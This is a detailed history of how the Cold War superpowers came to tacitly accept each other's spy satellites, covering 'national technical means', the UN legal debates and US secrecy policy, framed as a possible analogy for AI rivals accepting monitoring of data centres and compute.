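# How the Cold War superpowers came to tolerate each other's spy satellites, and whether rivals could accept being watched in the same way over AI

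## What were "national technical means", and what does it mean to accept spying tacitly?

A reconnaissance satellite gathers intelligence by photographing another country or intercepting its signals. The United States recovered its first film from one in August 1960, and the Soviet Union did the same in 1962. For the rest of the Cold War, each flew such satellites over the other's territory without asking permission. From 1969 to 1972 the two governments held the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which produced the ABM Treaty on anti-missile defences and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. They relied mainly on the satellites to check compliance with both agreements.

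This was a large change for the Soviet Union. In May 1960 its air defences had shot down a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, over Soviet territory. Twelve years later its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a promise not to interfere with American satellites, which by then could in many ways photograph the country as well as a plane could, or better. The Soviet government never officially explained the change, according to *Technology and politics*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Historians know the Soviet reasons mostly from private remarks and American intelligence estimates, while the American side is documented in thousands of declassified pages.

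### How the first satellites worked

American engineers first hoped to send satellite pictures down by radio. *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson, 2007) recounts that this project ran late, and in February 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower approved a simpler one under the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The satellite, CORONA, exposed ordinary film as it passed over the Soviet Union and wound it into a capsule. At the end of the mission, the capsule separated, and a small rocket slowed it. It then fell through the atmosphere and opened a parachute, which an aircraft tried to hook in mid-air over the Pacific. The first successful flight lasted one day and yielded more pictures of the Soviet Union than four years of U-2 spy plane missions. The government publicly presented CORONA as part of a scientific programme called Discoverer.

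Several days could pass before interpreters in Washington saw the film, so CORONA was a poor source of warning in a crisis, but it was still good for finding missile bases because concrete silos don't move. Its pictures covered huge areas and showed buildings, submarines, aircraft and tanks, but often lacked the detail needed to work out what a weapon could do. GAMBIT, which first flew in 1963, took photographs about as sharp as the U-2's. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, analysts found a target on CORONA's film, then had GAMBIT photograph it closely enough to calculate a missile's range or a bomber's load. HEXAGON, in service from 1971, combined CORONA's coverage with GAMBIT's sharpness and carried four return capsules.

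The Soviet counterpart was Zenit. Its designers adapted the Vostok spacecraft, which had carried Yuri Gagarin into orbit in 1961, and put cameras where the cosmonaut would have sat. The whole spherical capsule landed on Soviet soil with the cameras and film inside. Zenit first flew successfully in April 1962 as Kosmos 4, one of a long series of satellites that Moscow presented as scientific. In *Strategic Arms Limitation and Intelligence*, the CIA's director, Richard Helms, told an audience of American officials in 1971 that by 1970 the Soviet Union was launching about three times as many reconnaissance satellites as the United States. The ratio overstates the difference in effort, because each Zenit stayed up for only a week or two and then had to be replaced, but the Soviet Union plainly had a reconnaissance programme of its own to lose.

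In the same talk, Helms said that American systems could count missile silos, launch pads and aircraft. They could not show, from a hundred miles up, how many warheads a missile carried, and they gave only estimates of a warhead's power and accuracy. The CIA expected to detect a forbidden mobile missile programme, but thought it might need a year or so to do it. American analysts were still confident enough in their counts to state flatly in 1968 that the Soviet Union had built no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year, reasoning that CORONA would have photographed any.

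### A phrase that avoided the word "satellite"

"National technical means" are a state's own technical intelligence systems, chiefly satellites, when it uses them to check that another state is keeping a treaty. Ground stations, radars, ships and aircraft can count too. They are "national" because the state doing the checking owns and runs the equipment, and doesn't need the other state to let it in. The alternative was on-site inspection, which means sending people to the other side's facilities. American negotiators had demanded that since 1946, and Soviet negotiators had usually answered that inspection before complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence, publicly suggested that the United States could avoid this dispute by relying on its own ability to check. In 1970 the Soviet Union ruled out inspection altogether for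 the agreements then under discussion.

The phrase was a euphemism because it named only one use of the satellites, treaty verification. A photograph of a missile field can confirm that a country has built no more silos than it promised. The same photograph, from the same camera and orbit, can also help officers choose targets for a nuclear strike. SIPRI ranked satellite photography and signal detection as the most important sources for American target planning.

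Both governments had reasons to prefer the vaguer words. Helms told his audience that the United States wanted to keep some details of its programme from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials, he said, were very anxious that nobody discuss the subject, and would not explicitly agree to anything that might look like an infringement of their territory. He therefore expected any treaty to use a phrase like "national technical means", and said "we'll avoid a lot of problems by saying it that way". This was an American official's interpretation of Soviet motives, given in a secret talk, but the following year's treaties did use the wording he predicted. A few weeks after the signing, Helms (1972), in *Security Guidance Concerning National Technical Means of Verification of SALT Agreements*, reminded intelligence chiefs that official papers contained only that phrase, except that the president's message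 to Congress had given "a satellite in orbit" as an example of what the treaty protected.

The phrase's origin is less clear. Robert Perry, a RAND Corporation analyst, traced it to negotiations over a nuclear test ban in *The Faces of Verification* (1977). By his account, "existing means of detection" entered the discussions in 1961 and became "national technical means" in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, with the Soviet side supplying the word "technical". But none of the treaty's five articles deals with verification, and the phrase does not appear in NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963) or in the official British copy, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964). SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists date its first use in a treaty to the ABM Treaty of 1972.

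Perry was probably right about the ancestry, though. Records of the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee show that at the test-ban talks in Geneva in the spring of 1962, the American delegate complained that the Soviet approach rested entirely on "so-called" national means of detection. They also show that at another session a Soviet speaker argued that national detection systems were enough, because the Americans had just detected a Soviet underground explosion from thousands of miles away. The argument then was about seismographs and similar instruments, which nobody thought of as trespass. When the 1963 treaty came into force, the United States did watch for violations by its own means, including the Vela satellites, which could detect the flash of a nuclear explosion. The practice therefore existed in 1963 even though the treaty didn't mention it, which may explain the error.

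By the spring of 1969 American officials were using "national means of verification" to refer to their existing reconnaissance satellites. The phrase had been a respectable term for seismic monitoring, and the negotiators did not define its new meaning. In September 1970, ten months into the talks, Major Gordon Bass (1970), in *Debriefing on Vienna SALT Talks*, listed the definition of the phrase among the things that his employer, the National Reconnaissance Office, needed to find out. The office was the secret agency that ran the satellites. SIPRI found no definition in any of the treaties that relied on the term or in their protocols, although the same documents define a new type of missile in minute detail.

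### Four ways of leaving a spy alone

A government that does nothing about foreign spying may be unable to stop it, may be tolerating it, may have tacitly accepted it, or may have recognised it as lawful. These can look the same from outside, and much of the argument about the satellites is over which applied and when.

A country that can't stop another from spying on it hasn't necessarily accepted the spying. The U-2 flew over the Soviet Union from 1956, and for almost four years Soviet fighters and missiles could not reach its altitude. Moscow protested through diplomatic channels while it worked on better missiles, and it fired on the plane once it had a missile that could reach it.

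A state tolerates spying when it could act against it, or at least make serious trouble over it, but chooses not to because retaliation or a wider quarrel would be too harmful. It may still protest. The spying state gains some peace but cannot count on it lasting, because its rival has given no sign that it will keep holding back if it comes to weigh the risks differently.

Tacit acceptance means leaving a rival's activity alone without ever agreeing, in public or in writing, that it is allowed. Unlike under grudging tolerance, the protests stop and both sides begin to plan on the restraint lasting. SIPRI described satellite photography as accepted in this way. The Soviet Union dropped its objection in 1963 without any formal discussion, and the legitimacy of the practice remained "tacit and not explicit". The drawback is that the limits are never stated, so a Soviet article on space law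 could still maintain in 1979 that satellite monitoring became unlawful once it went beyond checking a treaty and gathered other intelligence.

Legal recognition is a statement, in a treaty or an official declaration, that an activity is lawful, which other governments can later cite. The 1972 agreements stopped just short of this. Each side made a binding written promise not to obstruct the other's national technical means, but the texts did not mention satellites and left what the term covered to a private understanding. Silence can also have legal effect. Under the doctrine of acquiescence in international law, a state that fails to object to an activity may lose the right to object later. The conditions are strict, but a state that wants to keep that right has good reason to put a reservation on record occasionally.

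A state that cannot easily stop spying can come to accept it. SIPRI thought it reasonable to assume that satellite photography won acceptance partly because it was hard to obstruct, since an opponent had to attack the satellite physically or hide large objects under camouflage. It compared this with telemetry, the radio signals that carry performance data from a missile during a test. Those signals are easy to jam or encrypt, and the Soviet Union began encrypting its own in the mid-1970s. If that reasoning is right, Soviet restraint towards photographic satellites is weaker evidence of goodwill than it appears, and a better anti-satellite weapon might have tested that restraint.

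In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling described how rivals can reach an understanding without stating it, a process he called tacit bargaining. Two opponents who share some interest, such as keeping a war small, watch what the other does and refrains from doing, and adjust their own conduct in response. They tend to settle on limits that stand out to both without discussion. When Schelling asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if no place had been arranged, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. One of his wartime examples was the non-use of poison gas in the Second World War. Both sides could recognise a limit of "no gas", whereas "only some gas" would have invited an argument about how much. The difference between an aircraft and a satellite would be a similarly obvious line, and rivals could respect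 it without agreeing on the exact height at which airspace ends. The theory shows how an unspoken bargain could hold, but it doesn't establish that Soviet leaders reasoned this way or that such a bargain existed.

Rivals in artificial intelligence (AI) have different things to hide than the Cold War superpowers did. Developers train an AI model by having computers process enormous quantities of data and adjust billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training and running a model both take compute, meaning processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Companies install these chips by the tens of thousands in data centres, large buildings that need a lot of electricity and cooling. Satellites can photograph these buildings but not the weights of a leading model, which fit on a few storage drives.

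### Timeline, 1955 to 1978

Most of the dates for the American satellite programme come from Richelson. The dates for the start and end of the SALT I talks come from University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* and Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

- **March 1955:** The US Air Force issues a formal requirement for a reconnaissance satellite.
- **July 1955:** Eisenhower proposes Open Skies, a plan for each side to photograph the other from the air, and the Soviet Union rejects it.
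- **January 1956:** The United States begins sending camera-carrying balloons across the Soviet Union.
- **July 1956:** The U-2 makes its first flight over Soviet territory.
- **October 1957:** The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.
- **February 1958:** Eisenhower approves CORONA.
- **May 1960:** Soviet air defences shoot down a U-2, and the United States ends its flights over the country.
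- **August 1960:** CORONA returns its first film.
- **March 1962:** The Pentagon orders secrecy for the details of all American military space programmes.
- **April 1962:** The Soviet Union flies its first successful Zenit.
- **July 1963:** The United States launches the first GAMBIT.
- **August 1963:** The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the partial ban on nuclear tests.
- **Autumn 1963:** The Soviet Union drops its objection to satellite photography.
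- **January 1967:** The Outer Space Treaty, which gives all states free access to outer space, opens for signature.
- **November 1969:** The SALT I talks open in Helsinki.
- **May 1972:** Nixon and Brezhnev sign the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement.
- **October 1978:** President Jimmy Carter publicly acknowledges that the United States photographs the Soviet Union from orbit.

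## On what grounds did the Soviet Union condemn spying from above?

The Soviet Union first condemned American spying from above as trespass, and on that ground it had a strong case. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory". The Soviet Union had not signed the convention, but the same rule was also customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it. Foreign military aircraft therefore needed permission to enter Soviet airspace. Eisenhower had in effect asked for it when he proposed Open Skies in July 1955, and the Soviet Union had refused.

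In January 1956 the US Air Force began releasing balloons that drifted across the Soviet Union with automatic cameras. Moscow protested in February and put captured balloons and cameras on public display. The American government maintained that they were for weather research, but it stopped the launches. Colonel Ned Hand, an officer in the satellite programme, described the Soviet argument in a talk on space law that the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) reviewed in 1966. Soviet lawyers, he said, relied partly on the Chicago Convention and partly on an old theory known as *usque ad coelum*, "up to the sky", by which a state's sovereignty has no upper limit. It therefore made no difference how high the balloons flew. (Hand was still calling them meteorological balloons ten years later.)

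Moscow had an even clearer case against the U-2. When Soviet air defences shot one down on 1 May 1960, American officials said that a weather plane had strayed off course. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet hands. Eisenhower took responsibility and defended the flights as necessary, but did not argue that they were lawful. The trespass was hardly in doubt, but the Soviet Union went further and asked the United Nations Security Council to condemn the flights as aggression. Only Poland voted with it. *Some Legal Implications of the U-2 and RB-47 Incidents* later examined whether an intrusion for reconnaissance amounts to aggression, among other legal questions.

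### Sputnik crosses every border

The claim that sovereignty had no upper limit had meanwhile become an embarrassment, because it implied that Sputnik, launched in October 1957, had violated the sovereignty of every country it passed over. According to Hand, Soviet writers looked for a theory that would make Sputnik lawful and "space espionage" unlawful.

No government protested against Sputnik or the satellites that followed it. In *Reconnaissance Satellites* (1967), the American lawyer Joseph Soraghan described the usual legal view that states, by not objecting, had allowed a customary rule to form under which satellites could pass over any country. Nobody settled where airspace stopped, but most writers put the boundary somewhere between the altitudes that aircraft used and the lowest point of a lasting orbit.

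The American government did not accept this freedom at once. In May 1958 the State Department's legal adviser, Loftus Becker, told a Senate committee that the United States had never recognised any upper limit to its own sovereignty. He said he had been informed that the atmosphere reached 10,000 miles up, so it would be "perfectly rational" to claim airspace to that height. Such a claim would have covered the orbit of every satellite launched by then. In his view, states had tacitly agreed only to scientific satellites, and only during the International Geophysical Year, the research programme under which both superpowers had announced their first launches.

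In 1961 the United States put a resolution to the UN General Assembly under which outer space was free for all states to explore and use "in conformity with international law". The Soviet Union joined as a co-sponsor, and the Assembly adopted it unanimously in December as Resolution 1721. After that, Moscow could hardly claim that a satellite was trespassing when it passed over Soviet territory. It could still argue that spying from space did not conform with international law, but it needed grounds other than the satellite's location.

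### Espionage at any height

The Soviet jurist G. Zhukov had offered such a reason in October 1960, five months after the U-2 affair, in the Moscow journal *International Affairs*. He argued that the height from which a state is spied on makes no difference to its security, so espionage from a satellite is as unlawful as from a plane. Soraghan counts the article among several Soviet works that extended sovereignty to whatever altitude security required.

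Robert Crane, an American specialist on Soviet strategy, pointed out a flaw in this version. If a threat to security was enough to make a satellite unlawful, any government could declare a Soviet satellite threatening and interfere with it. A government could even defend its own reconnaissance satellites by arguing that its security required them. Crane believed that Soviet lawyers had to reconsider the doctrine for this reason.

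By late 1962 Soviet delegates were using a narrower argument. They said that observation was unlawful if its object was "a secret guarded by a sovereign state", and that collecting such a secret intruded on the state's sovereign rights, whether it was done from a satellite, an aircraft or a ship on the high seas. Soraghan, an American, thought this rule suited the Soviet Union very well, because a closed society had a great deal to protect under it and open societies disliked it so much that they were unlikely ever to use it against Moscow. This is an inference about Soviet motives, but Soviet spokesmen presented the rule as a general principle.

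The Soviets also argued that the photographs were useful only for a first strike. Khrushchev, quoted by Zhukov, said that a country concerned only with defending itself had no need to know where another's missile bases were. Only a state that meant to strike first would want to know, so that it could destroy the missiles before they were fired in return. He had a point, given American target planning, but Soraghan replied that a country that had been attacked would need the same information. The attacker would probably hold some missiles back to threaten the survivors, and the victim, with few weapons left, would have to know exactly where those missiles were. Satellite photographs also showed how many weapons a rival had, and a government that knew the number had less reason to build more than it needed.

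### The clause against intelligence satellites

On 10 September 1962, the Soviet Union submitted a draft declaration of basic principles to the United Nations, according to the UN's *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1962). The declaration's eighth principle, reprinted in Carl Christol's *The International Law of Outer Space*, stated that using satellites to collect intelligence in the territory of foreign states was "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in its conquest of outer space".

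That wording was milder than the Soviet speeches. The draft did not declare such satellites illegal or give any state a right to act against them. Another of its principles even preserved the launching state's sovereign rights over whatever it put into orbit. The rescue agreement included a more practical sanction. States would normally have to return foreign spacecraft they found on their territory or salvaged at sea, but not those carrying equipment for gathering intelligence on another country. The Soviet Union could have used that exception to keep a stray American film capsule.

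American officials also objected to other parts of the declaration. It would have limited space activity to governments, shutting out private companies, and its sixth principle required prior agreement for anything that might hinder other countries' peaceful use of space. The United States thought this requirement amounted to a veto over its programme, but it did address a real grievance. In July 1962 the United States had exploded a nuclear device at high altitude, and that autumn the Hungarian delegate complained that the explosion had disrupted telecommunications and left radioactivity that hindered space exploration.

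In December the argument moved to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security. On the 4th, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1291st Meeting* (1962), the Hungarian delegate cited press reports of up to twenty American reconnaissance launches and accused Washington of hiding them despite its promise to provide full information on everything it launched. If the United States believed it had a right to spy on other countries, he said, it had to accept that they had the same right. The next day the Romanian delegate asked for a declaration condemning espionage by satellite. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1292nd Meeting* (1962), he objected that Resolution 1721 did not distinguish lawful activities in space from unlawful ones, among which he counted gathering information on other states' territory.

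### The American reply

Senator Albert Gore had given the American answer on 3 December, saying that observation from space was as consistent with international law as observation from the high seas. Ships had long watched foreign coasts legally from international waters, and satellites were likewise outside every state's territory. In April 1963 Leonard Meeker, then the State Department's deputy legal adviser, drew on Resolution 1721 to argue that if space was free to use, it was free to observe from. He listed useful kinds of observation, including spotting forest fires, measuring snow cover to estimate water supplies, and tracking icebergs and insect damage. Any ban on observation would have had to separate these uses from spying, although both rely on cameras pointed at the ground.

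Gore also had to answer the charge that reconnaissance was not "peaceful". Both governments had said since the 1950s that space should be used for peaceful purposes, and until 1963 Soviet spokesmen took this to exclude anything military. Gore took "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive. American lawyers pointed out that the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force, and that taking a photograph is neither. One of them had asked in 1959 what would become of the Charter's guarantee of self-defence if every military activity counted as unpeaceful.

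American writers also argued that the United States needed to observe the Soviet Union from above because it could learn little about Soviet forces otherwise, while the Soviet Union could learn a great deal about American forces from newspapers and public debates. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space* (1963), the law professor Howard Taubenfeld reported the American view that, in an age of nuclear missiles, a country had a legal right to know of a closed society's preparations for war because its survival depended on knowing.

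American speakers made this case in general terms, because their government would not discuss its own satellites. When Hand submitted his talk for review in 1966, the NRO recommended cutting a sentence about collecting intelligence by satellite, partly because it might lead to "provocative" discussion.

### Where each case was weak

The Soviet argument about espionage had little basis in international law. Nearly every country punishes spies under its own laws, but Soraghan noted that no state had ever claimed redress under international law for being spied on. Lawyers had also traditionally understood espionage as secret activity inside the victim's territory. The Hague Convention of 1907, which Russia had signed, defined a wartime spy as someone working undercover in the enemy's zone of operations. Soviet lawyers did not claim that a satellite in orbit was inside Soviet territory, so they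 had to widen the definition.

The Soviet claim did have some precedent. Courts had sometimes let a state act against conduct abroad because of its effects at home. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice allowed Turkey to prosecute a French ship's officer for a fatal collision on the high seas. Soraghan thought the Soviet claim differed from such cases mainly in its breadth, since it covered whatever a government decided to keep secret.

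The Soviet Union's own practice was the larger problem for its case. Soviet ships watched foreign coasts from the high seas, as other countries' ships did. Zenit, a Soviet spy satellite, had first flown successfully five months before the Soviet draft called such satellites incompatible with mankind's objectives. Moscow avoided openly contradicting itself only because it had passed Zenit off as a scientific satellite.

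American practice did not fit the American argument very well either. A claim that satellites are lawful because they fly above national airspace implies that spying within it is unlawful. Taubenfeld pointed this out in 1963, and added that the United States was still conducting such surveillance in some parts of the world. It had been flying U-2s over Cuba and China. Under the argument from need, the danger of surprise attack gave a state a legal right to look, but that right would cover a U-2 over Soviet territory as well as a satellite, so location would no longer matter. Zhukov had also held that location didn't matter, although he drew the opposite conclusion.

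The comparison with the sea was weaker than Gore made it sound. In April 1963 a Soviet delegate pointed out that coastal states maintained danger zones and restricted areas at sea, and that the United States and Canada required aircraft to identify themselves well beyond their coasts. The high seas were therefore not free for every purpose. But none of these restrictions prohibited looking at the shore from the sea, and the American argument relied only on the freedom to look.

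Earlier agreements did not settle the meaning of "peaceful." The Hungarian delegate cited the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which reserved the continent for peaceful purposes only. That treaty also bans military measures there, which could show that "peaceful" means non-military. It could equally show that negotiators who wanted a military ban had to write one separately. Soraghan found both readings tenable but considered the second, American one stronger.

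The Americans were more consistent about reciprocity than the Hungarian delegate implied. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Donald Quarles, a former deputy secretary of defence, had once said that the United States would not object to Soviet surveillance satellites. The American position therefore allowed what both countries were already doing. If the Soviet Union had applied its own position evenly, it would have had to condemn its Zenit satellites as well as the American CORONA satellites.

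### Little interest from anyone else

Soraghan found that most other governments seldom expressed strong views on reconnaissance satellites, "perhaps because they are little concerned". Those that did followed their allies. Britain and Australia opposed the Soviet clause, while Czechoslovakia and Romania supported it. Neutral countries took no position.

The debates of 1962 support his view. In September the United Arab Republic, as Egypt then called itself, submitted its own draft code. The draft would have limited all activity in space to "peaceful uses", a phrase both superpowers could accept, but it had no clause on intelligence. It also provided for the return of spacecraft without the Soviet exception for spy equipment. In the First Committee, neither the Peruvian nor the Japanese delegate mentioned reconnaissance. The Peruvian delegate wanted an international authority to settle disputes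 about space, while the Japanese delegate was worried about nuclear weapons in orbit and asked for better information about launches.

The Soviet Union therefore had little chance of getting its clause adopted. The outer space committee aimed to reach agreement without voting, so American and British opposition was enough to block the clause there. The British delegate told the First Committee that some of the Soviet principles were too politically controversial to belong in a legal declaration. On 14 December 1962 the General Assembly noted "with regret" that the outer space committee had made no recommendations on legal questions, and sent all the drafts back to it. In April 1963 the Soviet delegation submitted a revised declaration that still contained the clause against intelligence satellites.

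## Why did the United States keep secret what the Soviet Union already knew?

At the United Nations in 1962, American diplomats argued that any country could lawfully observe another from space, but they would not say that the United States was doing so. The government classified even the existence of its reconnaissance satellites until 1978. Officials called this classifying the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance, and they debated the policy among themselves for most of two decades.

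American officials believed that Moscow already knew about the satellites. Richelson recounts that in April 1962 a senior CIA official, Robert Amory, reviewed what the Soviets could have learned from the American press and from watching the satellites in flight. A few months later, a government committee wrote that there could be "little doubt" that the Soviet Union knew of the programme. The Soviets were probably unsure how good the pictures were, but the committee thought they could make a reasonable guess from what they knew of the U-2's cameras. American officials disagreed about what would happen if the United States admitted to the programme.

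### Leghorn's memo and the 1960 estimate

Richard Leghorn, who ran the company that developed CORONA's camera, Itek, thought openness would help protect the satellites from political attack. In an unclassified memo on the problem in April 1959, he argued that secrecy made people see the programme as espionage, the "worst possible" context in which to defend it. He proposed an "imaginative political action program" to change how the world saw it. Some of Kennedy's advisers later also warned that opponents could more easily portray a covert programme as illicit.

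In early August 1960, seventeen days before the first film came back from orbit, American intelligence agencies wrote in a formal estimate that they expected acknowledging the satellites would force the Soviet Union to react. The 1962 committee explained that Soviet leaders could tolerate what they knew privately, but would feel compelled to respond to a public American statement "for reasons of prestige".

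The U-2 affair, three months before the estimate, seemed to support this view, since Moscow had protested the flights only through diplomatic channels until they became public. But the precedent was imperfect, because Khrushchev himself publicized the affair before Eisenhower admitted anything.

Eisenhower was cautious, but he did not try to hide everything. He personally approved each use of GRAB, a satellite that intercepted radar signals, over Soviet territory. The Air Force's SAMOS satellite was public knowledge, and by the spring of 1960 the Air Force had largely given up restricting publicity about it, according to a National Reconnaissance Office history. That September, Eisenhower accepted that outsiders would assume the United States was working on sharper cameras than those of SAMOS, but he still wanted that work kept "black", meaning wholly unacknowledged. At a meeting the next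 month, officials suggested announcing false failures to mislead both the Soviet Union and the American public.

### Kennedy's compromise

The Kennedy administration extended the secrecy to SAMOS within days of taking office, by sharply cutting what it told the press about the satellite's second launch. In March 1962 the Pentagon classified the details of every military space programme, including those that were not sensitive. It reasoned that keeping quiet only about certain launches would show Soviet intelligence which ones to watch.

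By then Soviet diplomats had been protesting privately about the satellites for more than a year, and talks on disarmament and on the uses of space were both under way. Kennedy worried that American negotiators might accidentally bargain the satellites away. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962), dated 26 May, he asked the State Department to form a committee with the Pentagon, the CIA, NASA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He gave the committee five weeks to find a negotiating position that protected the satellites and their secrets but still allowed the United States to work for disarmament.

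The committee's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs*, later released by the CIA, took something from both sides of the argument. American officials would defend the principle that anyone could observe the earth from space, but would say as little as possible about what the United States was doing. They would say "observation of the earth" instead of "reconnaissance". They could also point out that the United States considered the cosmonaut Gherman Titov's observations from orbit peaceful. But they would not press for a vote at the United Nations on the legality of reconnaissance unless they expected to win it.

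The committee rejected a fully clandestine programme, with unregistered launches and public denials. The United States had already admitted that it was developing reconnaissance satellites, and it had proposed the UN resolution under which it now registered its launches. A denial would also have undermined its claim that satellite reconnaissance was legitimate. This was close to Leghorn's argument, but the committee concluded only that the government should neither confirm nor deny the satellites.

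Secrecy was already causing trouble with friendly governments. American negotiators had to resist apparently harmless proposals, such as advance notice of launches, and could not explain why. The committee feared the negotiators would be isolated on points whose importance "our enemies" understood better than "our friends". It therefore recommended telling allies and selected neutral countries about the programme, usually one government at a time, and only by word of mouth so that no document could reach Moscow.

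The committee also considered the danger of a Soviet attack on the satellites. It had reason to believe Moscow was developing an anti-satellite weapon that might be usable to some extent by 1963. The United States probably could not prevent an attempt, but it could try to make an attack more politically damaging for Moscow by building wide acceptance that space was free to all. American officials were therefore supposed to avoid drawing attention to their own work on such weapons. Kennedy approved the policy on 10 July 1962.

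### Proposals to tell Moscow

The committee had not examined whether to tell Soviet leaders privately. A State Department official had suggested this in the autumn of 1961, proposing to show Soviet officials a CORONA photograph. A CIA security officer replied, predicting "grievous damage", but Richelson notes that his only evidence was a list of the efforts the government had already made to keep the programme secret. In January 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, reopened the question in National Security Action Memorandum No. 216, asking the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA to study the arguments for and against disclosing American satellite capabilities to the Soviet Union.

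Officials were still discussing the idea in June 1964, when Adrian Fisher of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed an international archive of satellite photographs. According to the CIA's record of the discussion, *Meeting on Disclosure of U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance Program and Capabilities* (1964), both superpowers would submit pictures to a new organisation, which would store them and perhaps interpret them. Each would keep flying its own satellites and would probably decide what to hand over, and the United States would hold back its sharpest images. Fisher hoped that sharing some of the photographs would make satellite reconnaissance legitimate.

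The CIA objected that the Soviet government had not committed to endorsing reconnaissance and might exploit an American disclosure. The agency preferred the "tacit acceptance now prevailing". The officials at the meeting agreed that the United States should seek public acceptance, but wanted to begin by revealing what it knew about the Soviet satellites. They hoped this would show Moscow that its own secrecy could fail and prompt it to reveal its position. They set aside the idea of approaching Khrushchev privately, although he had begun to mention satellites in private.

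Walt Rostow, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, raised the idea of disclosure again in May 1966. Five senior officials answered him in the State Department's *Disclosure of U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance* (1966), the fullest surviving statement of the case for secrecy. They accepted that disclosure could provide a new basis for arms control and encourage civilian uses of satellite photography. But they warned that India and Pakistan might each suspect the United States of passing pictures to the other, and that Israel and Egypt might have the same suspicion. Soviet leaders might also boast of missiles that satellites could not find, and Americans might then demand more weapons.

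The five thought Soviet leaders were willing to tolerate mutual surveillance as long as it stayed secret. Public disclosure would force them to admit to their own people and armed forces that the Americans had seen through much of Soviet secrecy. They could not claim to be surprised without admitting they had been caught unprepared. China, by then a bitter rival, could also accuse them of colluding with Washington. The five expected Moscow to respond with a loud campaign against the satellites. They thought the Soviets were unlikely to shoot at one but would not rule it out.

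This account of Soviet thinking is plausible, but it was an American guess, and some of the people making it had an interest in the answer. Richard Helms, one of the five, was about to become director of the CIA, which helped to run the satellites. The group did advise reconsidering the secrecy if the United States ever had a disarmament proposal that depended on publicly acknowledged satellites.

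### Johnson speaks, Kissinger refuses

In March 1967 newspapers reported that Johnson had told an audience in Tennessee that satellites had reduced the guesswork about the military strength of possible aggressors. One magazine quoted him as saying, "They let me know how many missiles the enemy has." A security paper released by the National Reconnaissance Office lists the remark among recent examples of loose talk, along with NASA's published claims about how small an object a satellite could detect. That May a memo, probably by a CIA official, suggested admitting that American satellites could photograph objects three to ten feet across and keeping secret only what the better cameras could do.

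Officials rejected that kind of openness again in 1968, when the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to tell the Soviets, and then gradually the public, how the United States would check an arms treaty. Opponents replied that disclosure was irreversible and that the phrase "national means of verification" would work just as well. *The National Reconnaissance Program*, a paper the National Reconnaissance Office wrote after that decision, credited secrecy with the "gradual tacit acceptance" of the satellites but gave no evidence that secrecy was the cause. By then the Soviet Union was flying many reconnaissance satellites itself, which gave it an obvious reason to stop objecting.

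SALT I was the kind of agreement the 1966 group had in mind. In June 1972, two weeks after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it, the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, urged Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, to acknowledge the spy satellites. Laird argued that their existence was "widely known", and that acknowledging them would make it more believable that the United States could catch cheating without on-site inspection. Two of Kissinger's aides advised against it, and he turned Laird down within days, according to Richelson's *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance* (2007).

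The secrecy rule became harder to follow once officials had to defend arms agreements in public. In 1974 the CIA's director, William Colby, complained that anyone questioned about verification had to either break security rules or appear evasive. Two years later his successor, George Bush, asked President Gerald Ford to declassify the existence of the spy satellites without announcing it, so that officials could admit it when they had to. Ford's administration left the rule in place.

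### Carter's announcement

Carter faced the same problem as Nixon, because he was negotiating a second strategic arms treaty, SALT II, and had to persuade the public that the United States could verify it. The strongest advocates of disclosure in his administration were Paul Warnke, now head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state. Vance had been one of the five who advised against disclosure in 1966. His deputy, Warren Christopher, wrote that they wanted to reach people who "want SALT but worry about Soviet cheating".

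Intelligence officials doubted that an admission would achieve much. In the CIA's *Satellite Reconnaissance Security Policy Alternatives*, one dismissed acknowledgment without releasing any photographs as "an empty shell". Carter approved the admission anyway on 21 September 1978. American diplomats informed the Soviet Union and allied governments at the end of the month, and on 1 October Carter said in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center that the United States photographed other countries from orbit.

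Hardly anyone objected to the announcement. The State Department collected the responses two weeks later, and the CIA passed them on in *Reactions to the President's Acknowledgment of the Fact of Satellite Photoreconnaissance* (1978). Members of Congress saw it as something of a non-event, and nobody at the United Nations had visibly reacted. Australia wanted more information to brief its ministers. A Soviet diplomat named Vasev called photographic satellites the "backbone" of both sides' verification. He warned only that official acknowledgment might touch on other countries' sensitivities and complicate the work of the UN's outer space committee.

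However, the sceptics were right about the American public. The announcement did not settle doubts about verifying SALT II, and the State Department thought the government might have to say more about the satellites to overcome public cynicism.

### Was the secrecy necessary?

The Soviet Union's calm in 1978 is poor evidence of how it would have reacted in 1960 or 1962. In 1960 it had no working reconnaissance satellites of its own to lose, and in 1962 it was still asking the United Nations to condemn such satellites. By 1978 it had relied on its own for years and had promised in a treaty not to interfere with American ones. It also wanted SALT II, and the American government had told it about the speech in advance. These changes make it easy to understand why Vance changed his mind between 1966 and 1978.

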